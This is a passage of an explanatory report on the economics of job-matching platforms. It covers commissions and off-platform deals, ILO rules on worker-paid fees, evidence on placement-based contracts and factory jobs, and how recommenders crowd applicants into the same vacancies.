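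In the experiments, a recommendation was as persuasive as a guarantee, even though the platform had no money at stake in it. A platform that began recommending whoever earned it the most might therefore keep its influence until clients noticed. If recommendations redistribute work without adding to it, freelancers who aren't recommended will lose work. The experiments don't show that the platform abused this influence, since it was recommending people it had been prepared to guarantee. They also don't show how a household in Maputo would respond to an app's suggestion of a plumber.

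### Leaving the platform to deal directly

Commissions also give satisfied users a reason to leave. Say a household books a cleaner through an app every week for 1,000 rupees, and the app keeps 200. If the household and the cleaner exchange phone numbers and book directly, they can split that 200. Over 50 visits the commission comes to 10,000 rupees, although the app introduced them only once. They will stay only if the app's other services, such as secure payment or a replacement when the cleaner is ill, are worth 200 rupees a visit to them.

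Platforms commonly try to prevent direct deals by hiding phone numbers, forbidding such deals in their terms and closing the accounts of people who make them. Some domestic-work platforms track negotiations and payments through their apps, according to Fragale Filho and dos Santos Lima. A gentler approach is to give people reasons to stay, such as insurance, help with disputes or a lower commission on repeat bookings.

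The platform could also avoid building relationships that are likely to move off the platform. Sending a different cleaner each week makes a household less likely to settle on a regular one, though a regular household is often what a cleaner wants most. The ITUC makes a related objection to worker fees, arguing that anyone who can move workers between clients, and charges the workers for it, has a strong incentive to encourage turnover.

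A matching algorithm could learn to avoid good matches without anyone intending it. When a cleaner and a household start arranging work off the platform, their bookings stop, and the platform's records look the same as if they had fallen out. A model trained to predict repeat bookings will treat some of the best matches as failures and make fewer like them. The platform could briefly call clients who stop booking to find out which happened, though those who broke its rules may not admit it.

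Biscate and GetNinjas charge for contact details and let workers and clients arrange the rest themselves. They have no commission to protect, so they don't need to monitor users' messages. The drawback is that they earn nothing extra if the job goes well.

### When workers pay to find work

Labor law has long treated worker-paid fees as a special danger. Article 7 of the ILO's *Private Employment Agencies Convention* (Convention 181, 1997) prohibits agencies from charging workers, including jobseekers, any fees or costs, even indirectly. A government can allow exceptions for certain categories of workers and types of service if the exceptions are in the interest of the workers concerned. It must first consult employers' and workers' organizations, and must report the exceptions to the ILO with its reasons.

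One reason for the ban is debt, particularly among migrants, who may have to pay a recruiter long before their first wage. Suppose a domestic worker borrows 60,000 rupees at 3% a month to pay for a job abroad. If she can send back 6,000 a month, she will repay the loan in just over a year. If the job turns out to be worse than promised, the recruiter already has the fee and she still owes the money. Quitting may leave her with no way to repay it, and her employer can take advantage of that.

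The ITUC says platform fees can trap workers in debt and even lead to forced labor, but it gives no figures on how often this happens. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe, a lawyer for the transport workers' union federation, also describes recruitment fees as a possible element of forced labor. The danger seems much greater when a migrant borrows to pay a large fee than when a worker spends a few coins on GetNinjas, although small charges can add up for someone who keeps paying for leads without getting work.

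It is unclear whether Convention 181 covers charges for leads and applications. The convention defines an agency partly as a service for matching "offers of and applications for employment", so a website that matched jobseekers to salaried jobs and charged them to apply would seem to fit. A service that only provides information about jobs counts if the national authority decides it should. A plumber who buys a householder's phone number is a harder case, because he is looking for a customer and may not be seeking employment in the legal sense.

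An ILO paper, *A normative gap analysis on decent work in the platform economy* (2023), says that the organization's committee of legal experts reads the definition of an agency broadly but had taken no position on whether some digital labor platforms qualify. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *The role of digital labour platforms in transforming the world of work* reports that one major freelance platform got about 62% of its revenue from workers' fees and calls this contrary to international labor standards, which seems too definite given that the committee had taken no position. The figure does show how much money may depend on whether platforms count as agencies.

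Many countries are not bound by the convention. The page *Convention concerning private employment agencies* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 40 ratifications, including those of Ethiopia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Zambia. India, Brazil and Mozambique, the home countries of apna, GetNinjas and Biscate, are not on the list. Neither are Indonesia, Kenya, the Philippines or South Africa. National laws in countries that have not ratified the convention may still restrict fees.

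In June 2026, the ILO adopted its first treaty specifically on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193. It does not ban fees, but it requires governments to make sure that workers receive their pay in full, "subject to lawful deductions", and that platforms explain any deductions clearly. It also calls for protection against abuses in the recruitment of migrants. It takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it can't be in force before June 2027.

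Both unions and recruitment firms supported a ban on charging jobseekers fees. The draft of a non-binding Recommendation to accompany the treaty had included a paragraph on fees, and the ITUC wanted to move it into the treaty itself. The World Employment Confederation, the agencies' trade body, also regretted the lack of a ban in *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026). Agencies in many countries already cannot charge these fees and would presumably like their online competitors to face the same rule. In the end, negotiators could not agree on the Recommendation.

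Subasinghe argues that the new treaty still limits fees. He says that, read together with an older convention on wages, it bars platforms from making deductions on their own authority, including payments for getting or keeping a job. But the older convention covers only wage earners, as the ILO paper notes, and most platforms classify their workers as self-employed. His reading also concerns deductions from pay, while a tradesperson on GetNinjas pays before earning anything.

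De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, concludes from the record of the negotiations that the convention leaves out sites that merely publish adverts. But it can cover sites that structure the work, for example through matching, ratings or ranking. A simple job board that adds an AI recommender might therefore come under the convention.

### When fees improve matching

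Fees also pay for work that users value. Biscate, for example, cleared inactive workers off its list. A platform that charges no fees has to find the money elsewhere, such as by selling advertising or data. Charging for job posts can also discourage fake adverts, and a small application fee can reduce crowding.

Reputation gives platforms a reason not to use the most profitable ranking. In slides on their steering research, Barach and colleagues note that a bad experience with one seller can put a buyer off all the others on the platform, which then loses repeat business. This incentive should protect employers fairly well if they hire often and can tell when the candidates get worse. It gives less protection to a young person looking for a first job, who never finds out about the vacancies the app didn't show.

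Employer-paid fees can bring the two sides' interests closer together if the platform has to refund them when a worker leaves early. Suppose the platform in the earlier example returns the whole fee if the worker leaves within 90 days. If 30% of the people hired for job X and 90% of those hired for job Y stay that long, the expected fee falls to 60 rupees for X and 90 for Y. The platform now earns more by showing Y first. The refund changes the order only because people are less than half as likely to stay in X as in Y. If 60% stayed in X, its expected fee would be 120 rupees, and X would still come first.

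The money-back guarantee that Barach and colleagues studied closely resembles such a refund, but their experiments measured how clients responded to it, not whether it made the platform choose freelancers more carefully.

Refunds also reward the platform whenever a worker stays, even if she stays in a bad job because she has debts to pay. An employer could recover the fee by dismissing a good worker just before the refund period ends. A contract can weaken this incentive by reducing the refund each week, so that the employer has less to gain by that point. It could also let the platform keep the fee when the employer ends the job without a good reason, but someone would then have to ask the worker what happened.

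## Counting placements: short jobs, repeat hiring and easy cases

Employers ask for refund periods because a recruiter bills for a placement when the job starts, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The early date also makes placements a convenient target. A recruiter can count them every day and the employer can confirm each one, whereas finding out whether a worker is better off takes months and many phone calls.

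A worker who is placed in a job may leave within weeks, or might have found one without help. Counting placements also gives recruiters a reason to start with the people who are easiest to place. Governments ran into these problems long before AI recruiters existed, because they have for decades judged job centers and contractors by how many people they get into work.

### Six placements from one post

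A hypothetical warehouse has two identical packing jobs, each paying 12,000 rupees a month. In the first, workers stay for two months and the warehouse replaces each of them the next day, while in the second a single worker stays all year. The recruiter charges 2,000 rupees per hire, and each new worker costs the warehouse another 3,000 in screening, training and slower work in the first days. Everyone who leaves spends half a month without pay before finding the next job.

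| Over one year | Six workers, two months each | One worker, twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Placements | 6 | 1 |
| Months of paid work in the post | 12 | 12 |
| Recruiter's fees | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Employer's other replacement costs | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Workers' unpaid gaps | 3 months | half a month |
| Wages lost in those gaps | 36,000 | 6,000 |

Both posts provide the same amount of work. The high-turnover post earns the recruiter 10,000 rupees more in fees, but it costs the employer 25,000 more, including those fees, and the workers 30,000 more. A worker who kept moving between two-month jobs would earn about 115,000 rupees a year instead of 144,000, and the recruiter would record almost five successful placements.

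This can happen without anyone planning it. A recommender trained on hires gets six positive examples from the first post and one from the second, so it may learn to favor vacancies like the first. The earlier finding that ranking by hires does jobseekers little harm doesn't apply here, since it depends on the assumption that all jobs end at the same rate.

Short jobs aren't bad in themselves. A bricklayer in Delhi who is hired 250 times in a year is doing well, and a packer may leave after two months for something better. For day labor, counting paid days is more informative than counting hires. For longer jobs, a platform needs to know how long each one lasted and, ideally, why it ended.

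### Jobs people would have found anyway

In the surveys that Carranza and McKenzie collected, public and private agencies together accounted for only 9% of jobs in Albania and less than 1% in Mexico. They also cite an earlier review of job training and search programs, in which typically only two or three of every 100 participants found work because of the program. If 40 of those 100 are working six months later, the program can report 40 placements, although 37 or 38 of the 40 would have had jobs anyway.

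A large French trial measured this for contractors whose pay depended on placements. In 2007 the unemployment insurer, Unédic, hired temporary-work agencies, consultancies and international placement firms to counsel people at risk of long-term unemployment. The public employment service ran almost the same program with its own staff. In *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*, Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2014) followed 43,977 newly unemployed people assigned by lottery to the private program, the public program or the usual service. Advisers in both programs had at most 40 clients each, compared with about 120 in the usual service, and met them weekly instead of monthly.

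The contractors received 30% of their maximum fee when a jobseeker enrolled, 35% if she found a job within six months and the last 35% if she was still employed six months after that. The maximum was between €3,000 and €3,947, depending on the region.

Among participants, the public program raised the share who had left the unemployment register for a job within six months by 10.2 percentage points, from a little over 20%. The private program raised it by 4.5 points. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Contractors earned their full fee when a job lasted at least six months. On that outcome, the public program added 7.2 points and the private one 5.0, a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance.

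About 39% of participants in the private program found a job that qualified the contractor for its first success payment, but an estimated 34% would have found one without the program. Roughly seven in eight of these placements would have happened anyway. For jobs that lasted six months, the proportion was still almost four in five.

In the private program, counseling cost €1,321 more per participant than the usual service, and in the public program it cost €539 more. Dividing these amounts by the number of extra lasting jobs per participant gives about €26,000 per extra job in the private program and €7,500 in the public one. Both figures are rough because the effects on lasting jobs have wide margins of error. They may also be too low, since some participants probably got jobs that other jobseekers would have had.

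### The easiest people first

Economists use the term "cream skimming" for choosing participants who would do well anyway. Suppose Asha has an 80% chance of finding a job alone and an 85% chance with a recruiter's help, while Binita's chance is 20% alone and 40% with help. If the recruiter earns 2,000 rupees per placement, it can expect 1,700 rupees from Asha and 800 from Binita. It will sign up Asha first, even though its help increases Binita's chance of finding a job by four times as many percentage points.

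Once both women have signed up, the incentive reverses. Helping Asha adds only 100 rupees to the recruiter's expected income, but helping Binita adds 400. The recruiter earns most by leaving Asha to find a job herself and collecting the fee when she does.

The French contractors seem to have behaved in this second way. The people they enrolled had about the same job prospects as the control group, so there was no sign of cream skimming. The contractors also had little reason to be choosy, because each enrollment was worth around €1,000 to them. But their counseling helped the most employable people less. For someone whose prospects were one standard deviation above average, the program's effect was about five points smaller, enough to cancel the average gain.

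The public advisers' help did not depend noticeably on how employable people were, which suggests that the strongest candidates in the private program would have benefited from more attention. Behaghel and colleagues suspect that the contract was only part of the problem. Some contractors may have been less skilled at counseling, and they did not penalize jobseekers who stopped looking. Temporary-work agencies did worst relative to the public program, with an effect 10 points lower in the same areas.

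The United States has a longer record of such incentives. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the evidence on federal programs for disadvantaged workers. They concluded that performance targets had led to cream skimming and other strategic behavior but had not led programs to produce larger benefits for participants.

### Do early results predict lasting gains?

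One defense of placement counts is that they may still be the best cheap proxy. Managers can't wait three years to find out whether a program helped, and an early count is good enough if the people who do well at first also gain the most in the end.

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) funded American training centers starting in the 1980s. It judged the centers partly on trainees' employment and hourly wage when they left the program, and on their employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) compares these measures with the results of an experiment at 16 of the more than 600 centers, where a lottery gave some accepted applicants access to the program and shut others out for 18 months.

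An experiment can't show how much any one person gained, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without training. Heckman and colleagues therefore divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups, for example by education, race or time since their last job. For each group they estimated how much the program had raised earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. They then checked whether the groups with the best scores on the official measures had also gained the most.

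Groups that did better on these measures often had not gained more from the program. Among women, a group whose average wage on leaving was a dollar an hour higher gained about $578 less over 18 months, though this result fell just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Among men, groups with higher employment on leaving had larger earnings gains over 18 months but smaller employment gains over 30 months. No measure explained more than about an eighth of the variation between groups. Measuring 13 weeks after people left, rather than when they left, usually made the predictions worse.

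There are two likely reasons. A person who would have earned good money without the program raises a center's score but may gain little from it. Also, a program that encourages people to get more schooling may lower their earnings at first and raise them later, as Heckman, Heinrich and Smith point out in another chapter of the same book.

The same data suggest that cream skimming did little to reduce the program's total benefit. Heckman and colleagues made the strong assumption that the program did not change how people ranked by earnings. On that assumption, the bottom fifth of women had no earnings with or without the program, so they gained nothing. The other women gained about $800 over 18 months, almost regardless of rank. Choosing easier cases among those other women would have changed the total very little. It would still have changed who got help, which matters a good deal if the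 purpose is to help people whom employers overlook.

The estimates for individual groups are imprecise, and the analysis can't show whether the targets made staff work harder, which might have helped everyone. But four of the six similar studies that Heckman and colleagues found reached a similar conclusion, and the other two had mixed results. The study most favorable to the targets covered a program that trained fairly similar people for one occupation, home health care. A platform that recruits only delivery riders in one city may therefore lose little by counting placements, while one that lists everything from day labor to office work could lose a lot.

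Placements also look better than the measures they often replace, such as enrollments. Several Indian skills programs hold back part of a training provider's payment until trainees have jobs. Carranza and McKenzie quote researchers who found a "glaring lack of involvement of industries" in India's vocational training. Paying for placements forces schools to learn what employers want, which they can ignore when they are paid for enrollments. But placement figures don't show whether trainees would have gotten the same jobs anyway.

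### What a factory job was worth in Ethiopia

Even a placement that would not have happened otherwise is useful only if the job is better than what the worker would have done instead. Researchers in Ethiopia tested this by using a lottery to assign job offers.

For *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, Blattman and Dercon (2016) worked with a water bottler, a vegetable farm, a flower farm, a shoemaker and a textile and garment factory. Nearly 1,000 applicants, most of them unemployed women in their early twenties, had passed the firms' screening. By lottery, 304 were offered a job, another 285 received five days of business training and about $300, and the remaining 358 got neither.

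Almost a third of the people with job offers quit within a month, and 77% quit within the year. The firms found this inconvenient, but they were reluctant to raise wages and could refill the posts easily because new workers needed almost no training. If the firms had paid a recruiter for each hire, and had needed to replace each worker who quit only once, 100 posts would have produced 177 placements in a year.

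The job offers did not raise incomes. Factory work provided more hours than informal work but paid less per hour, and most people in the study had found full-time informal work by the end of the year. Among those offered jobs, 7.3% reported great difficulty with everyday activities, such as lifting things or walking a short distance, compared with 4% in the comparison group. The grant raised earnings by a third, but this was only about a dollar a week.

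*Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2020) found no lasting effect of either the job offers or the grants on income or employment after five years, and no sign of lasting damage to health. Only about one person in six was still doing factory work. Interviews suggested that people used factories as a safety net, taking a job when they had nothing else and leaving when something better turned up. A placement of that kind has some value, but counting it as a move into formal employment would greatly overstate that value.

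Other applicants gained more. Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein (2025), in *Do Factory Jobs Improve Welfare?*, studied 687 young women seeking work at an industrial park outside Addis Ababa. A randomly chosen group got help with their applications and transport to an interview. Eight months later, these women were more likely than the others to have a job, and their incomes were nearly 30% higher. Four years later the gains had largely disappeared, mostly because the other women had caught up.

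The most encouraging results come from a trial with 27 shoe and garment factories in five regions, which had far more qualified applicants than jobs. Researchers used a lottery to offer jobs to half of the eligible women who lived with a partner. *Jobs and political participation* (Aalen, Kotsadam and colleagues, 2021) reports that the offers increased formal employment and earnings even after about three years. For *Work and Motherhood*, Kotsadam, Pieters and Villanger (2025) followed 1,464 of the women for nine years. Those offered jobs had more savings and higher household income, even after most had left the factories. They also had about 5% more children, which Kotsadam and colleagues attribute to families reaching the financial security they had been waiting for.

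In these jobs, the women earned about $43 a month for working at least eight hours a day, six days a week. Only 57% of those working in the factories said they were happy there, and 23% reported health problems caused by the work. Almost all the women whom Aalen and colleagues interviewed described supervisors who shouted at them, insulted them or sometimes used force. Women with job offers also went to fewer community meetings, where people hear about local services and can raise complaints.

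It isn't clear why the results differ so much. The firms were different, and so were the applicants, most of whom were single in the five-firm study. Perhaps the married women had fewer other ways to earn money if they didn't get the job. If so, low-paid factory work might be worth a lot to one applicant and almost nothing to another, although a recruiter would count each hire as one placement.

### Paying for retention

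Retention payments, which depend on the worker still having the job some time later, directly address repeat placements. In the warehouse example, the recruiter could charge about 167 rupees for each month that someone it supplied was working there. Either post would then bring in 2,000 rupees a year. The recruiter would prefer the stable one, because it would have to find one worker instead of six.

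Governments have usually chosen fixed dates instead. Behaghel and colleagues describe British contracts that paid at enrollment, at the start of a job and after 13 weeks in work. A German contract with the firm Ingeus paid 56% up front, 10% on placement, 17% after 13 weeks and 17% after 26 weeks. These dates are easy to write into a contract, but they give the contractor no reason to care whether the job lasts beyond the final date.

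Paying later also means the recruiter has to cover its costs in the meantime. Behaghel and colleagues think the French contracts included a large payment at enrollment because firms would not otherwise have entered a new market. A small recruiter in Maputo would find the wait even harder. The recruiter would also have trouble proving that a cleaner was still in her job after three months, unless she was paid through an app or someone called her.

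In France, retention was a somewhat better measure than placement. About 36% of people in the control group found some job within six months, but only 21% found one that lasted six months, so counting all jobs equally would have hidden how many were short. Retention was still a poor measure of what the contractors had achieved, since most of the lasting jobs would have happened without them.

Whether staying in a job is a good sign depends on how easily the worker could leave. At the five Ethiopian firms, 77% of the people offered jobs quit within a year, which shows fairly clearly that they had better options, and a retention payment would have steered a recruiter toward other employers. But one woman in the 27-factory trial told interviewers, "I work for the sake of my child," and said she would otherwise have quit long before. A recruiter paid by the month would have kept earning from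 her for as long as she stayed and stopped earning from the women who quit, although the women offered jobs still had more savings, on average, than those who got no offer.

A monthly fee also gives a platform a reason to keep workers where they are. If it earns 167 rupees a month while a packer stays at the warehouse, it loses that income when she moves to a better job she found elsewhere. It could reduce this risk by no longer showing her other vacancies. To prevent this, the contract could let the platform keep collecting the fee for the rest of the year if she moves to a higher-paying job, whoever the new employer is.

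## Congestion: when separate recommendations crowd the same jobs

A platform could have perfect estimates of how good each job is for each worker, be designed solely to benefit workers, and still waste most of their effort by ignoring other applicants when it makes each recommendation. Suppose ten cleaners want work on the same morning, and the same hotel vacancy is the best match for all of them. Each would have an 80% chance of getting it if she were the only applicant. A recommender that ranks jobs separately for each worker sends all ten to the hotel, which hires one. Sending them to ten different vacancies, with a 50% chance at each, would lead to five hires on average.

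Each recommendation looked right by itself, because an 80% chance is better than a 50% chance. But the prediction stopped being true when ten cleaners acted on it, and each one's chance fell to 10%. Nine of them paid bus fare and were rejected, the hotel had ten people to interview for one post, and nine other employers got no applicants.

The French recommenders described earlier work this way, and Bied and colleagues say that in a crowded market this could change the hiring chances the systems are meant to predict.

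### What one more application costs other people

A worker deciding whether to apply weighs her bus fare against her chance of getting the job. She has no reason to consider how her application affects the other applicants. Horton and Vasserman illustrate the size of that effect with a simple example in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*. If applicants' suitability for a job is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of A applicants will score A / (A + 1) on average. Adding a tenth applicant therefore raises the average best score from 0.900 to 0.909.

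The tenth applicant therefore has a one-in-ten chance of getting the job, but she improves the employer's expected hire by less than 0.01. Most of her expected gain comes from lowering the other nine applicants' chances. She still benefits from applying if it costs her less than a tenth of what the job is worth to her.

Sometimes the error goes the other way. If a worker is the only person to apply to an overlooked vacancy, the employer gains a lot, and she doesn't count that gain either. Some jobs can be crowded and others neglected even without a recommender. If ten workers each pick one of ten vacancies at random, on average three or four vacancies get no applicants. A platform has information on the whole market, so its recommendations could reduce this imbalance or worsen it.

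### A market where cheaper applications don't help

In *Managing congestion in matching markets*, Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria model a market in which both sides respond to crowding. Each application costs a worker c. An employer collects applications for a while, then reads them one at a time, also at a cost for each. Reading an application shows whether the applicant suits the job, but not whether she has already taken another. The employer makes offers to suitable applicants until one accepts. Workers take the first offer they get.

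Let p be the chance that one application brings an offer. On a scale where a job is worth 1, a worker who sends m applications gains on average

1 − exp(−mp) − cm

The term exp(−mp) is the chance that she gets no offer. She keeps applying until the benefit of one more application equals its cost, and at that point her chance of getting no offer is c / p.

In a hypothetical market with two workers for every job, half of the workers go without even if nearly all the jobs get filled, so c / p must be one half. If c is 0.01, p is 0.02. Each worker sends about 35 applications, at a total cost of 0.35, for a 50% chance of a job, which leaves her a net gain of 0.15. If c halves, p also halves and everyone sends twice as many applications, so each worker's total cost is still 0.35 and the extra competition cancels the saving.

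With five workers per job, applying uses up 89% of the value workers collectively get from being hired. Arnosti and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the commons" and describe the market as application-limited. Such markets typically arise when workers outnumber jobs, as they do at the Delhi labor chowk.

A cap on applications can recover much of the loss. The table applies Arnosti and colleagues' equations to the same invented market. It assumes that half of applicants suit any given job and that reading an application costs the employer 0.05.

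| | No cap | Cap of five per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Applications each employer receives | 69 | 10 |
| Workers who get a job | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Worker's spending on applications | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Worker's net gain | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Employer's net gain | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Without the cap, an employer reads only about three of its 69 applications before filling the job. The cap nearly triples workers' gains and reduces employers' gains by about 2%. It also slightly reduces the number of matches, because a few employers happen to get no suitable applicant who is still available.

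In this model, the number of matches is the wrong target. Extra applications never reduce matches, so a platform that maximized matches would never introduce a cap, even one that made workers much better off. Its managers would conclude from the second row of the table that the cap had failed.

### When employers give up

In the model's other kind of market, jobs outnumber workers and applying is very easy. Most workers find a job, but they apply to many, so an employer who reads an application and makes an offer often learns that the person has already taken another job. Arnosti and colleagues call this a screening-limited market.

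In one of their examples, there are eight workers for every ten jobs, and finding a suitable applicant costs a tenth of what a hire is worth. Once workers send about 20 applications each, the average worker receives ten offers and can accept only one. An employer then has to find ten suitable people per hire, which uses up the entire value of hiring, and some employers stop reading applications. In markets like this, the right cap on applications makes both workers and employers better off. In the example, it could raise employers' average gain from zero to a little over half the value of a hire.

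This kind of wasted contact is common on real platforms. Arnosti and colleagues cite a study of Airbnb by the economist Andrey Fradkin, in which hosts rejected or ignored 49% of inquiries. A guest whose first inquiry failed was half as likely to book anything. Biscate's clients had a similar experience when they phoned plumbers who didn't answer.

### Caps, charges and pay

A platform can also reduce crowding by charging for applications, as GetNinjas does with its coins. In the model, a charge and a cap are equivalent for employers but very different for workers. To bring applications down to five per worker in the invented market, the cost of each application would have to rise from 0.01 to almost 0.07. Workers would then spend about as much on applications as they did with no cap, with most of the money going to the platform, and would end up very slightly worse off than before.

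Returning the revenue from application fees to workers would change that result, though it might encourage people to open several accounts. Arnosti and colleagues note that the predecessors of Upwork, a freelance site, limited how many applications a freelancer could send, and that Upwork later began charging for them. A cap would have been better for freelancers, but it brings in no revenue.

Lower pay would also reduce applications, but reaching five each this way would require cutting the job's value to the worker by about 85%.

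The model leaves out wage bargaining, so workers can't compete by accepting less and employers can't attract people sooner by paying more. Arnosti and colleagues say it applies most directly to markets where prices matter little, such as dating sites. In Delhi, where the day rate halves by the afternoon, some of the competition probably leads to lower pay instead of wasted applications, and a cap on applications would do little to keep pay from falling. Depending on the market, a single cap may also hold back only the most skilled applicants or only the least skilled, and employers with easy jobs to fill may make fewer hires.

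### A cap that employers could switch off

The best test of a cap comes from a large online market for remote work such as programming and data entry. For four months the platform randomly divided about 46,000 job posts into two groups. In one group, it hid each post from further applicants after 50 applications or five days, whichever came first. An employer who wanted more applicants could reopen the post by pressing one button.

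*Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) reports that this soft cap cut the number of applicants by 11%, with no discernible effect on whether the employer hired anyone or on the quality of the match. In earlier results from the experiment, Horton and Vasserman reported that only about 7% of employers pressed the button. Wages, hours worked and feedback did not noticeably change. An application to a capped post was about 17% more likely to succeed.

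Most posts never reached the limit of fifty applications, but about a tenth of posts received some 40% of all applications, so the limit still affected many jobseekers. Many of the applications it prevented would have gone to employers who had already chosen someone. The amount of waste is more surprising because jobseekers on this site could already see when an employer had posted a job and roughly how much competition there was.

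Fewer applications did almost no harm to hiring, which agrees with the model. It is less certain that workers gained overall, because those who met a closed post could apply elsewhere, perhaps to uncapped posts in the other half of the experiment, and a better success rate might encourage everyone to apply more. Horton and Vasserman argue that workers would still be better off. A cap also favors whoever applies first, and applications on this site most often arrived about half an hour after an employer posted the job. A domestic worker who can check her phone only in the evening would lose to people who are online all day, so a platform might do better to hold applications for a day and then choose which to forward by a rule other than order of arrival.

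### Showing workers how crowded a job is

A gentler approach is to tell workers about the competition and let them decide. *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search* (Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, 2021) reports three experiments run in 2019 on Jobs on Facebook, a free job board that mainly listed full-time jobs requiring no college education. Millions of people took part, around three-quarters of them outside the United States. While still scrolling through the list, some saw how many others had already applied to a vacancy.

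Applications to vacancies with fewer than five applicants rose by 3.8%, and applications to crowded ones fell. There was no sign of herding, in which a popular job attracts still more applicants because it looks popular. When the platform instead hid how long ago each employer had posted its vacancy, people sent 1.8% fewer applications and concentrated them more on the same jobs. Jobseekers had apparently been using a vacancy's age to guess how crowded it was.

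These shifts are small and don't show that workers gained. Total applications also rose by less than 1%, and each extra one adds a little competition for someone else. Employers were very slightly more likely to look at applications from people who saw the counts, but the experiments could not measure hires reliably. Bhole and colleagues call the effect on jobseekers' welfare ambiguous.

They also found that the vacancies with the most applications were largely the ones the platform had displayed most often. This could mean that good jobs are popular, or that the platform's ranking creates much of the crowding. In the second case, changing the ranking would be more direct than warning people about its effects.

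### Spreading recommendations with optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from many warehouses to many shops at the lowest total cost, when each warehouse has a fixed stock and each shop has limited room. In a job recommender, workers correspond to warehouses and vacancies to shops. Each worker receives a fixed number of recommendations, and each vacancy can appear in only a fixed number of them.

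The software starts with an ordinary table of match scores. It converts each score into a penalty, which is lower for better matches, and then searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty that respects both limits. In an invented example, Joana and Marta are looking at two vacancies, and the scores are their chances of being hired.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Joana | 90% | 80% |
| Marta | 80% | 30% |

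If the platform ranks jobs for each woman separately, both see job A first, and at most one gets a job. If each vacancy can appear only once, the platform could show job A to Joana, who has the better chance of getting it, and job B to Marta, for an expected 1.2 hires. Showing job B to Joana and job A to Marta raises the expected number to 1.6, and optimal transport selects this plan. Compared with the first plan, it lowers Joana's chance of being hired by 10 percentage points and raises Marta's by 50.

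*ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2023) builds this step into the training of the recommender. The model is trained both to predict which jobs people will apply to and to keep the transport cost low. A weight sets how much the second aim counts. At zero, the system is an ordinary recommender. Higher values spread workers more evenly across jobs, usually by showing some of them jobs that suit them less well.

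The researchers tested ReCon on ten days of past applications from the Flemish public employment service and another ten from CareerBuilder. At some settings it spread recommendations more evenly with little or no loss of accuracy, and it often did better than two rival methods that reorder a finished list. It took longer to train than both the recommender it was based on and one of the rival methods.

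These tests used old data, so no jobseeker saw ReCon's suggestions. They counted a recommendation as accurate if the person had applied to that job. If a hundred people had applied to one vacancy and only one had been hired, a system would still have scored well for recommending it to all hundred. The measured loss of accuracy may therefore overstate what jobseekers would lose from being spread across more jobs.

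ReCon gives every vacancy the same share of attention, even though a warehouse may need fifty packers and a household one cleaner. The formula allows for unequal shares, but the platform would need data on how many openings are left. Mashayekhi and colleagues describe a simpler system proposed by LinkedIn's engineers, which forecasts how many applications each post will attract, then lowers the scores of posts likely to get too many and raises the rest.

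### Congestion-aware recommendations in use

New York City's high school admissions offer a rare live trial, though with schools instead of jobs. Students rank the programs they want, and a central algorithm assigns the places. The school system also tells each student which programs are almost certain to accept them. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, first simulated what would happen if the school system recommended every suitable high-performing program to every eligible student. Acceptance rates dropped sharply, even among students with a predicted chance of 99% or more. Students with few good programs nearby were the worst affected. Workers who can afford to travel only to the few jobs in their own district might have the same problem.

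The researchers then limited how many students would hear about each program, using the previous year's admissions to estimate how many it could take. In a randomized experiment, 16.4% of the 444 students who received recommendations applied to a recommended program. In the comparison group, 10.5% applied to a program the system would have recommended to them. In the first group 5.6% got a place, compared with 3.3% in the second, a difference that is suggestive but could be due to chance.

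No student who received recommendations was rejected by a recommended program. This is weak evidence that the limits work, because only 25 of these students could realistically have been rejected, and in the comparison group only one of 28 was rejected. With so few students, there might have been little crowding even without the limits. The limits also go out of date. When Chiang and colleagues recalculated them with the next year's applications, the safe number of recommendations had fallen to zero at four of the 15 programs.

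*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial with actual jobs, covering about 800,000 French jobseekers and 40,000 workplaces. The system chose recommendations to maximize total expected employment rather than to give each person the best list. Applications to the recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to an average firm. But people sent only a few more applications to those firms, so the rate of finding short-term jobs rose by just 1%.

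### Good advice that stops working when everyone gets it

If advice crowds people into the same jobs, it should help less as more of them receive it. Researchers in Denmark tested this in a trial that covered everyone then receiving unemployment benefits, about 92,000 people. They had to log in to the public employment website at least once a week. Some saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had chosen. Others saw suggestions for related occupations, based on moves earlier jobseekers had made, and a third group saw both. The researchers also randomly varied the share of jobseekers in each region who got any of this advice.

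The results, in Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, depended heavily on that share. In regions where fewer than half of jobseekers got advice, hours and earnings over the following year rose by 8.5% to 9.5% for those who saw either kind of information alone. Where more than three-quarters got it, they did no better than people without advice. (A later summary by the same economists, IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, gives the gain in the first group of regions more cautiously, as over 5%.)

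Application records suggest this happened because, in the regions with the most advice, people who received it applied to the same occupations as one another. Jobseekers without advice did not lose, and may have gained, because the advised jobseekers were applying elsewhere.

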